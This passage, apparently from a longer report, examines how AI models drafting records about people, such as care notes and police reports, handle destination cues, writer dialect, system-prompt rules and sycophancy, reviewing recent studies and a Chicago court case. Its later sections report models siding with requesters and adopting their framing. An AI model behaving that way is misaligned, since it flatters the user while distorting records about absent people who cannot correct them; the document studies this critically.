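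Some cues to a text's destination are also cues to who wrote it. A social worker with a degree might write "Mr Hale disclosed a recent fall; informant reports alcohol use". A home carer writing in her second language might put "he fall last week maybe 2 times, neighbour say he drink". Both notes could go into the same file. If a model treats professional-sounding text more carefully, Mr Hale's record will depend partly on his visitor's education.

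Nobody appears to have tested this for care notes, but two studies have measured how a user's language affects a model's other judgements. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and placed each one before a fixed question, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor or whether the user qualifies for a government benefit. Each question contained the facts needed to answer it, so the answer should not have depended on the user's identity.

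Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B often gave different answers to different groups of users. In some of the five subject areas, more than half of the questions got significantly different answers for Black and White users, or for women and men. Both models told women and non-binary people that they qualified for benefits less often than they told men, although gender did not affect eligibility.

These figures show how often Kearney and colleagues could detect a difference, but give little indication of its size. With thousands of conversations per question, even a slight shift can be statistically significant. In the questions about starting salaries, the largest average gap was just over $400. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions about which each model was most uncertain, where a small influence is most likely to change an answer. The conversations differed in subject as well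 as style, and some people may have stated their identity outright.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) separated style from content more carefully. Language models rewrote Americans' complaints about financial companies, with instructions to preserve every fact. They rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, which combined two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of social status. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each possible decision, then decided whether the person who complained should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

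Complaints written in a style that suggested an older, more educated or wealthier writer got slightly more generous remedies. But on 1,000 complaints that Priest had held back for the final test, the share who got money differed by no more than half a percentage point between groups. Changing the relevant facts had an effect 49 to 387 times as large as the biggest difference between styles, depending on the model.

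The decisions on individual complaints were less stable. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. For 22.9% of complaints, GPT-5-mini did not make the same decision on all 36 versions. Little of this variation was related to the writer's apparent background, and much of it came from incidental differences in wording. Some rewrites changed a fact, and one AI auditor flagged important changes in 3.3% of rewrites and another in 11.7%. But decisions varied almost as much among the versions that neither auditor flagged.

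Priest's experiment is better evidence about style alone, while Kearney and colleagues' is closer to ordinary use, where people reveal themselves through both what they discuss and how they write. Priest's results suggest that when a model has to guess a note's destination, arbitrary differences between notes may be a bigger problem than large differences between groups of workers. The carer could describe the same visit in two ways and get a careful record from one and a loose summary from the other.

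It may also be hard to tell which cues a model has used. When asked, GPT-4o-mini described the writer as young for 96% of the versions and as college-educated for 92%, so its answers barely distinguished between them. Its decisions still varied with the writing style. An operator therefore can't rely on asking a model whether the carer's English affected its note.

Priest also tried removing the cues. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote every complaint in one plain style before deciding, its education and status gaps shrank by 94% and 87%. But the same rewriting reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make either model's individual decisions clearly more stable. It would also make a text's destination harder to guess, because it would remove the professional vocabulary that the model needs as a cue.

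### The agent who asked for "a narrative for a report"

In one US case, the text's destination was fairly obvious. In the autumn of 2025, protesters, journalists and clergy sued the federal government over immigration agents' use of force around Chicago. Judge Ellis (2025) ruled in their favour at an early stage of the case, *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, and on November 20 she published a long opinion explaining why she did not believe the government's account.

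A footnote describes a 42-second body-camera clip in which an agent asks ChatGPT to compile "a narrative for a report" from a brief sentence about an encounter and several images. Ellis adds that if agents write their use-of-force reports with ChatGPT, that is one more reason to doubt them and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports," which the footage revealed.

The footnote documents one request ("at least one instance") and the criticism is conditional, although news coverage made this sound like a finding about agents in general. Ellis doesn't quote ChatGPT's reply in the footnote or say what the finished report got wrong. Elsewhere she gives examples of reports that the footage contradicted. In one, an agent wrote that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile", although the video showed them standing there when agents first used force. A model might supply that kind of characterization,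 but she doesn't connect this example with ChatGPT.

Her findings also carry less weight now, though the agent's request is on video. In *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2026), judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit cancelled her order, which they considered far too broad. They said that the order's factual basis was open to debate and that courts in future cases should not adopt her findings without more detailed analysis.

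The word "report" in a request about a law enforcement encounter is about as strong a cue as a general chatbot will get that its text will become an official record. But the agent did not supply the facts that such a report needs. Lauer (2025), in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*, explains that courts judge force largely from the perspective of the particular officer at that moment. A few pictures can't show what the agent noticed or feared. Ian Adams, a criminologist who advises on AI in policing, told Lauer that a request like this amounts to "begging it to make up facts". Companies that make report-writing software for police have said that programs using images aren't effective enough, so their products rely largely on body-camera audio.

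A model could therefore have guessed correctly where its text was going and still written a bad report. The guess would have helped only if the model had then asked the agent what happened or left visible gaps for the agent to fill. It might have made things worse, because a model that recognizes a use-of-force report can fill in what such reports usually contain, including the threat that justified the force.

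### Asking the user

The worker usually knows more about where the text is going than the model can infer, so the model could ask, "Is this for your own notes or for Mr Hale's file?" OpenAI's Model Spec encourages this in principle. Under the spec, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's aims, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

Having the assistant ask the user when a detector flags a chat solves much of the base-rate problem. In the invented example, the assistant would ask in 670 of the 10,000 chats, or about one in 15, and 180 of those chats would involve a record. The other 490 users would each lose a few seconds, which is much better than getting the wrong kind of text. The assistant would still not ask about the 20 records that the detector missed.

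Models vary in how readily they ask questions. Cahyono and Subramanian counted the questions in five models' replies to requests for life advice. DeepSeek's chat model asked six or more in 61% of its replies, while GPT-4o asked none in 42% of its replies. These are old models, and advice about leaving a partner probably calls for more questions than a care note does. A worker with five visits to write up would soon stop answering if the model asked six questions about each.

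Her answer may also be wrong by the end of the day if she says "just for me" and then changes her mind. She might learn that this answer produces a shorter draft and give it every time. When a transcription tool drafts a note automatically after a meeting, there may be nobody to ask.

If the assistant can ask only one question, it may do better to ask about the facts than about where the text is going. "Did the neighbour see him drinking?" would improve the note wherever it ends up, and asking the immigration agent what the other person did first would do the same for the agent's account. But questions about the facts bring more of the subject's personal details into the chat. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project warned in Lauer's report that an agent who uploads images to a public version of ChatGPT loses control of them. Mr Hale might reasonably object to a general chatbot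 collecting more details about his drinking, even to make the note more accurate.

### Assuming that any text about a named person may be filed

The assistant could also treat every text about a named person as a possible record, without guessing where the text is going. This protects subjects whose visitors write informally, and it still works if the worker later decides to use the text differently.

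A name is a poor test, however. People ask chatbots for birthday speeches, short stories and complaints about politicians, all of which contain names, while a careful worker may replace "Mr Hale" with "my client" for privacy. The rule would therefore apply to the birthday speech but miss the care note. A better test is whether the text describes a real person's behaviour, health or character to someone who might act on it. This brings back some guesswork, but the model can apply the test using only the request, without predicting what the worker will do.

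Assuming that the text will become an official record also does little harm if the assumption affects only accuracy, since rough notes need to be accurate too. The model can still guess where the text is going when deciding whether to include dates, headings and a list of unanswered questions, because the worker can ask for a different layout if the guess is wrong.

For a general chatbot, this is a better starting point than a detector alone. The assistant should ask where the text is going only when the cues are strong and the answer would change what it writes, for example whether it includes the worker's own theory about the falls. In a product built for care records, the operator can usually answer that question in advance.

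## Does it help to tell the model where its text is going?

An operator can tell the model in the system prompt where its text is going, but no one appears to have published a test of how much this improves records about people. Experiments on related tasks suggest that naming the destination has inconsistent effects, and that specifying how the model should write works better.

### OpenAI's "interactive" setting

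OpenAI once planned to give its models a little of this information. The first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, described a setting called "interactive" that would show the model whether its reply was for a conversation or for a program to process. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed the same distinction among the default behaviours, as "the different needs of interactive chat and programmatic use".

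The setting governed style. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, a newsletter commentary on that first version, treats it as an on-off switch for "no yapping", a popular instruction to keep replies short. The setting did not cover who would read the text, how long anyone would keep it, or whether it described a person. A care note could be written with the setting on or off, since one worker might draft it in a chat window and another might use a tool that fills in a form.

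By October 2025 OpenAI had removed the setting. The only setting listed in that month's version was a limit on the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model can write. The model now treats its output as part of a conversation unless the developer or user indicates otherwise, for example by asking for "just the code". OpenAI has revised the document twice since then and mentions no replacement in its summaries of those revisions in *Model Release Notes* (2026).

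Training may have been one obstacle. Interconnects points out that a model with two modes needs large, balanced sets of examples for both, and that developers must keep one mode from getting worse as they improve the other. A setting with separate values for care files, police reports and private notes would be even harder to train. Instructions in ordinary language don't need special training for each destination, so they are more practical for most operators.

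A model that isn't told its token limit may stop far too early, which is one reason to tell models about their circumstances. In 2024 John Schulman, who led this stage of training at OpenAI, said that the company didn't yet tell models the limit but planned to. He partly blamed unfinished answers on training that had penalized models for running out of tokens.

OpenAI's distinction between conversations and programs could cause trouble in a recording tool. In one of its examples, a developer asks the model to add type labels to some code and return only the code, which contains a bug. The model should add the labels without mentioning the bug, though in a chat it should point the bug out. A tool that puts drafts straight into a form resembles the first case, so the model might not mention that the worker forgot to ask how Mr Hale fell. In another example, the developer forbids ordinary replies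 but gives the model a function for asking questions. A recording tool could avoid the problem in a similar way, by including a "To check" field.

### A signal for Mr Hale's file

A destination signal could cover the type of document, its readers, the decision they will make, the sources the model may use, who will review the draft, and what to do when evidence is missing. The operator of a care-recording tool might write:

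> You are drafting a note of a home visit for an adult's care file. The support worker who made the visit will check the note before saving it. A manager who has never met the adult may use it to decide how much home care to provide, and the adult may also read it. Use only the worker's account of this visit. Do not add details just because such notes usually contain them. For each statement about health or behaviour, say who saw it or said it. Keep the speaker's own words when they express doubt or give an amount. Do not add a diagnosis, motive or label. If the worker gives an opinion, record it as the worker's, with the reason given. Include second-hand remarks only if they affect care or suggest a danger. If something a reader needs is missing, list it under "To check" instead of guessing.

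The prompt doesn't name Mr Hale because it has to work for every visit. With his worker's two remarks, it should produce something like this:

> Mr Hale said he fell "last week, maybe twice". A neighbour said Mr Hale had been drinking.
>
> To check: how he fell and whether he was hurt; whether the neighbour saw him drinking, and when.

Two parts of the prompt correct defaults that suit conversation better than files. OpenAI advises its models to express uncertainty when it would or should influence the user's behaviour, and to consider how a wrong answer could harm the user. Here the user is the support worker, who would suffer little harm if the note were wrong about the drinking. Naming the manager and the person described gives the model a reason to consider them too.

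OpenAI also wants the assistant to leave out details that are both uncertain and inessential. That avoids clutter in a chat, but nobody can tell from a file that the model left anything out. A manager may assume that the worker asked about injuries and found none. The "To check" list shows what is missing.

The sentence about the reviewer has to be true. If the tool saves notes without anyone reading them first, a list of questions for the worker is useless, and the operator should have the model state in the note itself what information is missing.

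### Why rules work better than a label

An operator could instead write only "This is an official record." The model would then have to infer how its writing should change. It might add attribution, but it might also use a stiffer tone, hedge everything or copy stock phrases from other official records.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested how models fill such gaps. The researchers listed 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some out of each prompt, and measured whether the model met them anyway. Models often met the unstated requirements, but not consistently, and their performance on these was more likely to get worse when the model changed than their performance on stated ones. If a council relied on a label, its notes could lose their attributions after a routine model update, even though nobody had changed the prompt.

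Rules are also easier to test. Two managers could disagree about whether a note reads like an official record, but they would probably agree on the answers to these questions.

| Rule | Question about Mr Hale's note |
|---|---|
| Say who saw or said it | Does the note attribute the remark about drinking to the neighbour? |
| Keep words for doubts and amounts | Does it still say "maybe twice"? |
| Add no labels | Does it name a trait or illness that nobody mentioned? |
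| Show what is missing | Does it list how he fell as something to check? |

A second model can do some of this checking if the rule is precise enough. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) is about protecting teams of medical AI models from malicious instructions hidden in text. It includes a prompt that tells a model to label every sentence of a clinical record as an observation or an interpretation. A patient's report of three weeks of chest tightness is an observation, and "most consistent with stable angina" is an interpretation. A conclusion is an interpretation no matter who reports it. If a sentence mixes the two or isn't clearly an observation, the model must label it an interpretation.

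"Has an alcohol problem" is clearly an interpretation under this rule. The neighbour's remark is harder to classify, because he may have seen Mr Hale drinking or guessed from the way Mr Hale walked. It counts as an interpretation under the instruction for unclear cases, which seems right when the worker doesn't know which happened. But the researchers wrote the rule for security, and it might need changes to work well on care notes.

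An operator can't keep adding rules to a prompt indefinitely. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that performance fell when every requirement was put into one prompt, because the models had trouble with long, complex instructions. Newer models may cope better, but it still makes sense to reserve the prompt for preventing errors that would mislead a reader and let a template handle dates and headings.

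### Study notes or a hospital protocol

*Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, November 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of a text's destination. The researchers asked models to help with a document whose central claim was false, and varied what the user wanted it for. They called the stakes high when a text would reach a defined audience through a channel with institutional or professional authority, so that people would act on it as vetted information. Low-stakes texts had neither the audience nor the authority. This distinction is close to the one between a record and a private draft, although the researchers adapted it from guidance on medical software.

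In one example, a young man has a stab wound to the chest and needs doctors to drain the fluid around his heart. The false document recommends draining the space around his lungs. The low-stakes user wants help using it to expand "my personal study notes", while the high-stakes user is updating an emergency department's protocol. The prompts differ only in their opening sentence, which states the user's purpose. This is a paired-prompt test, which gives a model the same task twice with one feature changed.

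The researchers began with 150 exam questions in health, psychology and economics. They kept the 86 that had a believable wrong answer and that all five models got right at least 80% of the time without seeing a false document. Not knowing the answer therefore couldn't explain why a model repeated the false claim. Another model turned each wrong answer into a social media post, an encyclopedia-style article and a formal paper.

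The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. Claude Opus 4.8 scored their replies on six measures. The main comparison of stakes used the health questions and the encyclopedia-style articles.

| Measure | What the model had to do | Effect of high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Produce the text requested | Lower for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, little or no change for the others |
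| Conflict detection | Point out that the central claim conflicts with what it knows | Similar at both levels overall |
| Alternative | After refusing, offer something concrete instead | Markedly more common for GPT-5.4 and Qwen |
| Correction | Replace the false claim with a better-supported one | Modest, in no consistent direction |
| Attribution | Show what came from the document and what came from the model | Modest, in no consistent direction |
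| Reader agency | Give readers enough to check the claim themselves | Modest, in no consistent direction |

Luo and colleagues expected a well-behaved model to comply less and flag more as the stakes rose, but none of the five models did so consistently across their comparisons of stakes, subject and format. Compliance is the least useful of these measures for care notes, because if a model refused to write up Mr Hale's fall, the worker would just have to do it herself. Many of the replies counted as refusals in this experiment were still helpful. The researchers read 74 of them and found that only nine offered nothing at all, while some contained a corrected draft.

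The models flagged false claims about as often when the stakes were low as when they were high. This is also less of a concern if every text should meet the same standard for truth, because a model should then point out a false claim in study notes as readily as in a hospital protocol. But the models missed false claims worryingly often. In the high-stakes requests, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, and a claim like "has an alcohol problem" is plausible.

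The more formal the false document was, the less clearly the models attributed claims to it. If the same happens with care records, a model summarizing a hospital letter might present the hospital's opinion as fact, even though it would attribute the same opinion if it came from a neighbour.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether a good destination signal would work. Both versions of its requests named a destination, but neither explained how to write for it, and no version left the destination out for comparison. The researchers used no system prompt, and they leave open how much improved prompting would help. The task was also different. Training can teach a model how to treat a stab wound, but not whether Mr Hale drinks, so the model has to detect that the evidence is thin.

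*ContextAdapt* (2026) reports larger effects that are harder to predict. The researchers scored how appropriately 12 models handled values such as honesty and confidentiality in professional scenarios. Raising the stakes changed the score by more than 20 percentage points in 43 of the 144 combinations of model, profession and value. The score rose in 38 of these and fell in five. On one kind of scenario, ten of the 12 models did worse at high stakes, and Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 92.5% to 30%.

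In the medical scenarios about honesty, several models reliably disclosed information when omitting it would have serious consequences, but were much less likely to when the consequences seemed minor. That is a good argument for a signal, because a neighbour's remark on a doorstep seems minor, and the model may not realize that someone could use it to set Mr Hale's care hours unless the operator says so. But because five combinations got worse, an operator should test the signal on the model it uses.

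### Praising caution and praising confidence

Operators might ask for a general attitude, such as "be careful", instead of writing rules. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) tried two opposite attitudes on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, using arithmetic and calendar problems with exact answers. One version of the prompt praised caution and rewarded hedging when the model was uncertain. The other praised competence and rewarded confident, concise answers. They ran each version 24 times at medium reasoning effort and 24 times at high.

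| | Caution | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, medium effort | 15 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Correct, high effort | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Answers with a hedge | 3 to 4 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Wrong but confident answers | 4 | 8 |

At medium effort, the cautious wording produced more hedging but the same accuracy. At high effort, it produced three more correct answers, which could easily be luck with so few runs. The drop in confident errors is more interesting, though it is also based on only a handful of answers. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the wording mostly changed the mix of errors rather than the model's ability. That change could still be useful in a file, because a manager is more likely to question a doubtful sentence than a confident one.

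Results on arithmetic from an old, small model are a poor guide to the size of this effect in care notes. But the study also tested code repair, where exam-like wording at high effort made the model 26 percentage points more likely to use the required format, though no more likely to pass the checks on the repair itself. A label such as "official record" might likewise improve a note's headings without correcting the mistake about drinking, and an operator could check for this.

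Ahmed and colleagues also asked the model for academic references. In one prompt, they demanded exactly three DOIs, the codes that identify publications, and forbade hedging. The model supplied three in only 25% to 35% of its replies. In another, they let the model express uncertainty, and nearly three-quarters of the replies contained no references. Letting a model leave gaps is valuable because an invented reference is worse than none, but the model can leave too many. An assistant with a "To check" list might put Mr Hale's injuries there even if the worker had described them. Whoever tests the prompt should therefore look for invented details and also compare the listed gaps with the worker's account.

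The same study included a prompt warning the model that someone would review its reasoning. With this prompt, the model made two confident errors, compared with four when asked for a brief answer, but its accuracy hardly changed. The prompt also asked the model to show its steps, so the result can't isolate the effect of mentioning a reviewer.

### Asking for facts and inferences separately

A more specific instruction is to separate what someone observed from what the model infers. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) describes a test on a related task, explaining patterns in data about people's mood, sleep and activity. In one case, a student's mood was unusually low on a day with 8.25 hours of sleep and 10,632 steps. GPT-5 nano was asked what might have contributed, and its prompt included "soft reminders" to separate observations from interpretations and to flag weak evidence. The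 model still offered causes and psychological interpretations that the data didn't support.

In another case with the same reminders, the assessment found that the model gave an unsupported cause, treated an association as a cause, overstated its certainty and inferred a condition. These individual examples show that reminders can fail, but not how often. GPT-5 nano is also a small model from 2025.

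The task itself probably made the reminders less effective. A model asked to explain a bad day will look for an explanation, and honestly answering that the data don't show one looks like failing the task. Mr Hale's worker would create the same conflict by asking "Why does he keep falling?" under a system prompt that forbids speculation. She would do better to ask for the note first and then ask for possible explanations in a separate, private request.

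*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) found a similar problem when models judged young people's mental health from their social media conversations. The models' reasoning often turned an observed event into a stronger psychological claim. The paper proposes that a system report separately what it observed, what it inferred and what has not been established, and that it be allowed to abstain or ask for more information.

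A care form could have separate fields for different kinds of information. "What people saw or said" would contain Mr Hale's account and the neighbour's remark. "Worker's view" would stay empty unless the worker gave one, because the assistant's inferences don't belong in the file. "Not known" would include whether Mr Hale drinks regularly. Nobody has tested whether fields work better than reminders, but they make a misplaced inference easy to spot, because a worker who finds "alcohol problem" under "What people saw or said" can ask who said it.

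### Missing and false labels

In a general chatbot, nobody will usually tell the model where its text is going. A developer shouldn't take a missing label as proof that the text is private. If the rules about attribution and doubt apply to every text, a missing label will leave Mr Hale's file without some dates and a list of gaps, but it won't make the file false.

The same approach limits the damage from a false label. A worker who always picks "My notes" instead of "Care file" will paste an incomplete note into the file, but not one full of guessed diagnoses.

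Software can catch some false labels by checking what the worker does with the text. If she chose a different label but then presses "Save to file", the tool could redraft the note from her original account under the rules for files and show her the differences. It can't do this if she copies the text into another program. A label can also be wrong in the other direction. If a care tool drafts the minutes of a team meeting as a visit note, the people at the meeting will quickly notice.

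### When the text moves on

A label that is correct when the note is written can go out of date. The sample prompt describes the reader as a manager deciding on home care, but a court might read the same note two years later to decide whether Mr Hale can manage his money. The model may have left out his remark about an unpaid bill because it had no bearing on his care, in which case the court could not learn of it from the note.

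An operator can't list every future reader for the model, but it can at least have each note state its purpose and date, for example "Written after a home visit to plan care". The court is then less likely to take the lack of any mention of money as evidence that there were no money problems. Each sentence that reports what someone said should name the speaker, so that the attribution isn't lost when the sentence is copied. If an assistant later summarizes the note for the court, its prompt should state the note's original purpose. If the worker's first account still exists, a new document should be based on that instead of the old note.

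Telling the model what decision its text will inform can also bias the text. *Context Over Content* (2026) reports that automated judges became more lenient in most tests when their prompts described the consequences of their verdicts. A model told that its note will determine Mr Hale's care hours might similarly make him sound frailer, apparently out of kindness. The operator should name the decision so that the model can tell what is relevant, but avoid hinting at a preferred outcome. The operator can also compare notes written with and without the decision in the prompt. If Mr Hale seems to need more help in one set than in the other, the decision should be removed from the prompt.

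### More hedging without more accuracy

Telling the model that a file is important may only make it write "possibly" more often. This happened in the arithmetic experiment at medium effort, and an operator could easily mistake it for success because the notes would sound more careful.

The problem is visible in where the hedges fall, not in how many there are. Suppose a note contains ten statements and the evidence for two of them is weak. One draft hedges all ten, so only two of its ten hedges (20%) fall on weak statements. Another hedges three, including both weak ones, so two of its three hedges (67%) do. Both drafts warn the reader about the weak statements, but only the second helps find them. Asking for sources, as the sample prompt does, avoids much of the problem.

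### When the worker or the operator wants something else

The system prompt may require attribution while the worker types "just put that he drinks". OpenAI ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, so the model should still attribute the claim to the neighbour. That protects Mr Hale, but the same ranking could frustrate a worker with a good reason to depart from the prompt. She might want a private list of questions for the next visit and get a formal note instead.

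The operator can avoid much of this by listing in the prompt what the worker may change. The list could reasonably include the length, headings and destination, but not removing the source of a claim or turning a guess into a fact. The prompt should also allow for new evidence. If the worker replies, "No, I smelled whisky on him myself", the model should record that she smelled whisky on him, since she isn't contradicting the operator.

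Workers also need to know that these rules exist. An on-screen line such as "Drafting for: care file. Sources stay in" would explain why the assistant won't remove the neighbour as a source, and would let the worker correct the destination if it is wrong.

An operator that benefits from a slanted record is a harder case. A council short of money could have its supplier add the instruction "Begin with what the person can do, and keep descriptions of difficulties brief." A note that followed this respectful-sounding instruction could make Mr Hale seem to need less help than he does, even if every sentence were true. A police force could ask for a full account of what a suspect did and a short one of what the officers did. The model would have no obvious reason to refuse either instruction, and the worker might struggle to correct the slant, because the operator outranks her.

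This objection has only a partial answer. The operator could keep the exact prompt with each note, so that Mr Hale's representative or a court could read it later. An outside body could also run the same visits through a neutral prompt and compare the results. Written instructions are at least easier to inspect than a manager's hints to staff about what to play down. But someone has to be allowed to see them, and at present even the worker usually can't.

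## Whose account does the assistant write down?

Suppose Mr Hale's worker had added to her request, "I think he's drinking again, and that's why he falls." If the assistant then writes that drinking causes his falls, the note matches what she already thinks, so she has little reason to question it. Mr Hale might have mentioned a loose carpet, but he isn't part of the conversation.

Sycophancy usually harms the person it pleases, as when a chatbot praises a bad business plan and the user loses money on it. When an assistant writes a record that sides with the requester, it harms the person the record describes instead. Later readers can't correct for the sycophancy, because the file normally contains the note but not the request that produced it.

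A model might write to please the manager, the council or the company that built the tool, as well as the requester. Their interests can conflict. A worker who is fond of Mr Hale might like him to sound frail, while a manager with few hours of home care to give would find it easier if he seemed to be coping.

Training gives the requester an advantage. Developers train models partly on people's choices between two replies. Cheng, Yu and colleagues report in *ELEPHANT* (2026) that, in such data, the preferred replies to advice questions validated the user slightly more often than the rejected ones (38% against 33%). The people those users were asking about had no part in choosing the preferred replies.

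### Taking the requester's side

The best evidence that models side with their users comes from research on personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts. On average, the models affirmed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. On the Reddit posts, they affirmed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time.

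The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. Those who got sycophantic replies were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. They also felt more certain that they were right.

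None of the experiments included a neutral reply, because people often took neutrality as approval. The figures therefore combine the effect of hearing "you were right" with the effect of not hearing "you were wrong". Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it but didn't weaken its influence. A worker who knows that software drafted her note might still become more confident in her own view after reading it in the note.

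A support worker is usually a witness to someone's troubles rather than a party to a quarrel, so these results may apply to her only loosely. A police officer who reports using force is much closer to the position of the forum posters. In an exploratory finding, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which matters in both cases because the other person is the subject of the record.

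Sycophancy in a note would usually be less obvious than flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms it can take, including leaving out an uncomfortable point and matching the user's certainty when the evidence is weaker. In Mr Hale's case, the assistant could drop his "maybe" or turn the worker's "I think" into a plain statement, and either change would look like routine editing.

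### The same dispute told by each side

One way to detect this bias is to give a model each person's version of a quarrel in a separate conversation. *ELEPHANT* did this with 1,591 pairs of accounts. The first account in each pair was a forum post, and readers had judged its writer not at fault. The second was GPT-4o's rewrite of the post from the other person's point of view. When asked only for a verdict, the 11 models judged both narrators not at fault in 48% of pairs on average. In longer replies, they accepted both narrators' framing of events in 76% of pairs.

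GPT-5 found both narrators not at fault in only 22% of pairs but accepted both framings in 81%, so a model can be fairly consistent about who was at fault and still tell the story the way the requester told it. The framing figure matters more for care notes, which seldom assign fault but always describe events from some point of view.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the verdict test on newer models, using 1,000 pairs. They tested each model both through its API, which companies use to build products on it, and through its public app. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators.

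| Model | Through the API | In the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Klem and Peters couldn't tell which features of the apps caused the differences. But a company that tests its care tool through an API evidently learns little about what happens when a worker describes the same visit to a consumer chatbot.

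Some figures from ordinary use are consistent with this. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Questions about relationships nearly always involve another person who isn't there to give their side.

The newest models may have largely stopped favouring a speaker just for being the user. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) compared how much blame models assigned after reading a forum poster's own account and after reading a neutral, third-person version of the same situation. On its scale, 0.5 means no difference and a higher score means deference to the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

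This is consistent with the two-sided tests. Each narrator in a quarrel chooses what to mention, so a model with no bias towards its user could still find both narrators blameless by believing what it read. For records, missing information is a harder problem than bias, because even a model trained to be less eager to agree wouldn't know what Mr Hale would have said.

None of these experiments concerns official records, and all of them test advice or judgements rather than summaries. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) comes closer to care work. It tests whether four models' answers about using fictional bus stops in dementia care get worse as the user applies more social pressure, but those answers are guidance for staff, not notes about residents. For policing, *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that a model could repeat victim-blaming language from an officer's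 statement, though it doesn't measure this risk.

### Writing for a known reader

People adjust a description to suit whoever will read it. In *"Saying Is Believing"* (1978), the psychologists Higgins and Rholes had students read about a man and then describe him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students made their descriptions fit the reader's attitude. Afterwards, their own memory and opinion of the man shifted towards what they had written. Students who expected to write a description but never did showed no such shift.

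If workers react as the students did, a slanted note could change what a worker remembers as well as what her manager reads. This is less certain when an assistant writes the note and the worker only approves it, because the students who changed their minds had written the words themselves.

Tetlock (1983), in *Accountability and Complexity of Thought*, asked people for their views on issues such as capital punishment. Those who expected to justify their answers to someone whose politics they knew moved their stated views towards that person's. Those who expected to answer to someone whose views they didn't know considered more sides of the question. In a 1989 study, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found that people who had already committed themselves to a position tended to defend it instead. An assistant would therefore do better to ask the worker what she saw before drafting the note than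 to challenge her conclusion afterwards.

The person described in a record may also read it. Delbanco, Walker and colleagues (2012), in *Inviting Patients to Read Their Doctors' Notes*, followed about 100 American primary care doctors whose patients gained online access to their notes. Depending on the survey question and the site, 3% to 36% of the doctors reported changing what they wrote.

Kind, Fowles and colleagues (2011) compared notes at a Minnesota practice where rheumatology patients gained access to their notes and lung patients did not. Of five measures of frank or judgmental language, only mentions of mental health changed differently in the two departments, becoming less frequent among the rheumatologists and more frequent among the lung doctors.

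This weakly supports the idea that naming Mr Hale as a reader would keep labels out of his note, but it also suggests that useful information could be left out. A doctor who stops mentioning depression may spare the patient's feelings but leave the next doctor uninformed. An assistant writing for Mr Hale might drop "difficult", which would improve the note, or the neighbour's remark about drinking, which his doctor may need.

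These studies suggest that a destination signal should name the reader's job and the decision, but not the reader's opinions. For example, it could say "A manager will use this to plan home care", but adding "The manager thinks he exaggerates" could encourage the model to agree. If the signal also says that the subject will read the note, as the sample prompt for Mr Hale's file did, it should require the model to keep relevant facts that the subject may dislike.

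All of this is an analogy that someone needs to test in models. The students may have wanted the reader to like them, whereas a model will never meet the manager. But models learn from text people wrote for particular audiences, and could pick up the habit from it.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports a result that partly parallels Tetlock's. Two models mirrored a user's perspective more when they could accurately infer the user's views from earlier conversations. Access to those conversations alone did not have this effect.

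An assistant told to write for two readers may still favour one. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested models with pairs of conflicting personas that had equal authority, and 45% of the replies followed one persona and dropped the other. When one persona represented buyers' interests, 62% of the apparent compromises leaned towards the buyers. A note meant for both the manager and Mr Hale could similarly serve only the manager.

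### Companies with a stake in the report

The company that supplies an assistant may have an interest in what a record contains. Stanley (2026) makes this argument in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. Companies that sell report-writing software to police also sell equipment that appears in the reports. Axon sells Tasers, drones and licence plate readers, and Motorola Solutions sells face recognition and surveillance cameras. Either company could set its software to leave a product out or describe it favourably, and outsiders know little about the prompts and training behind these tools.

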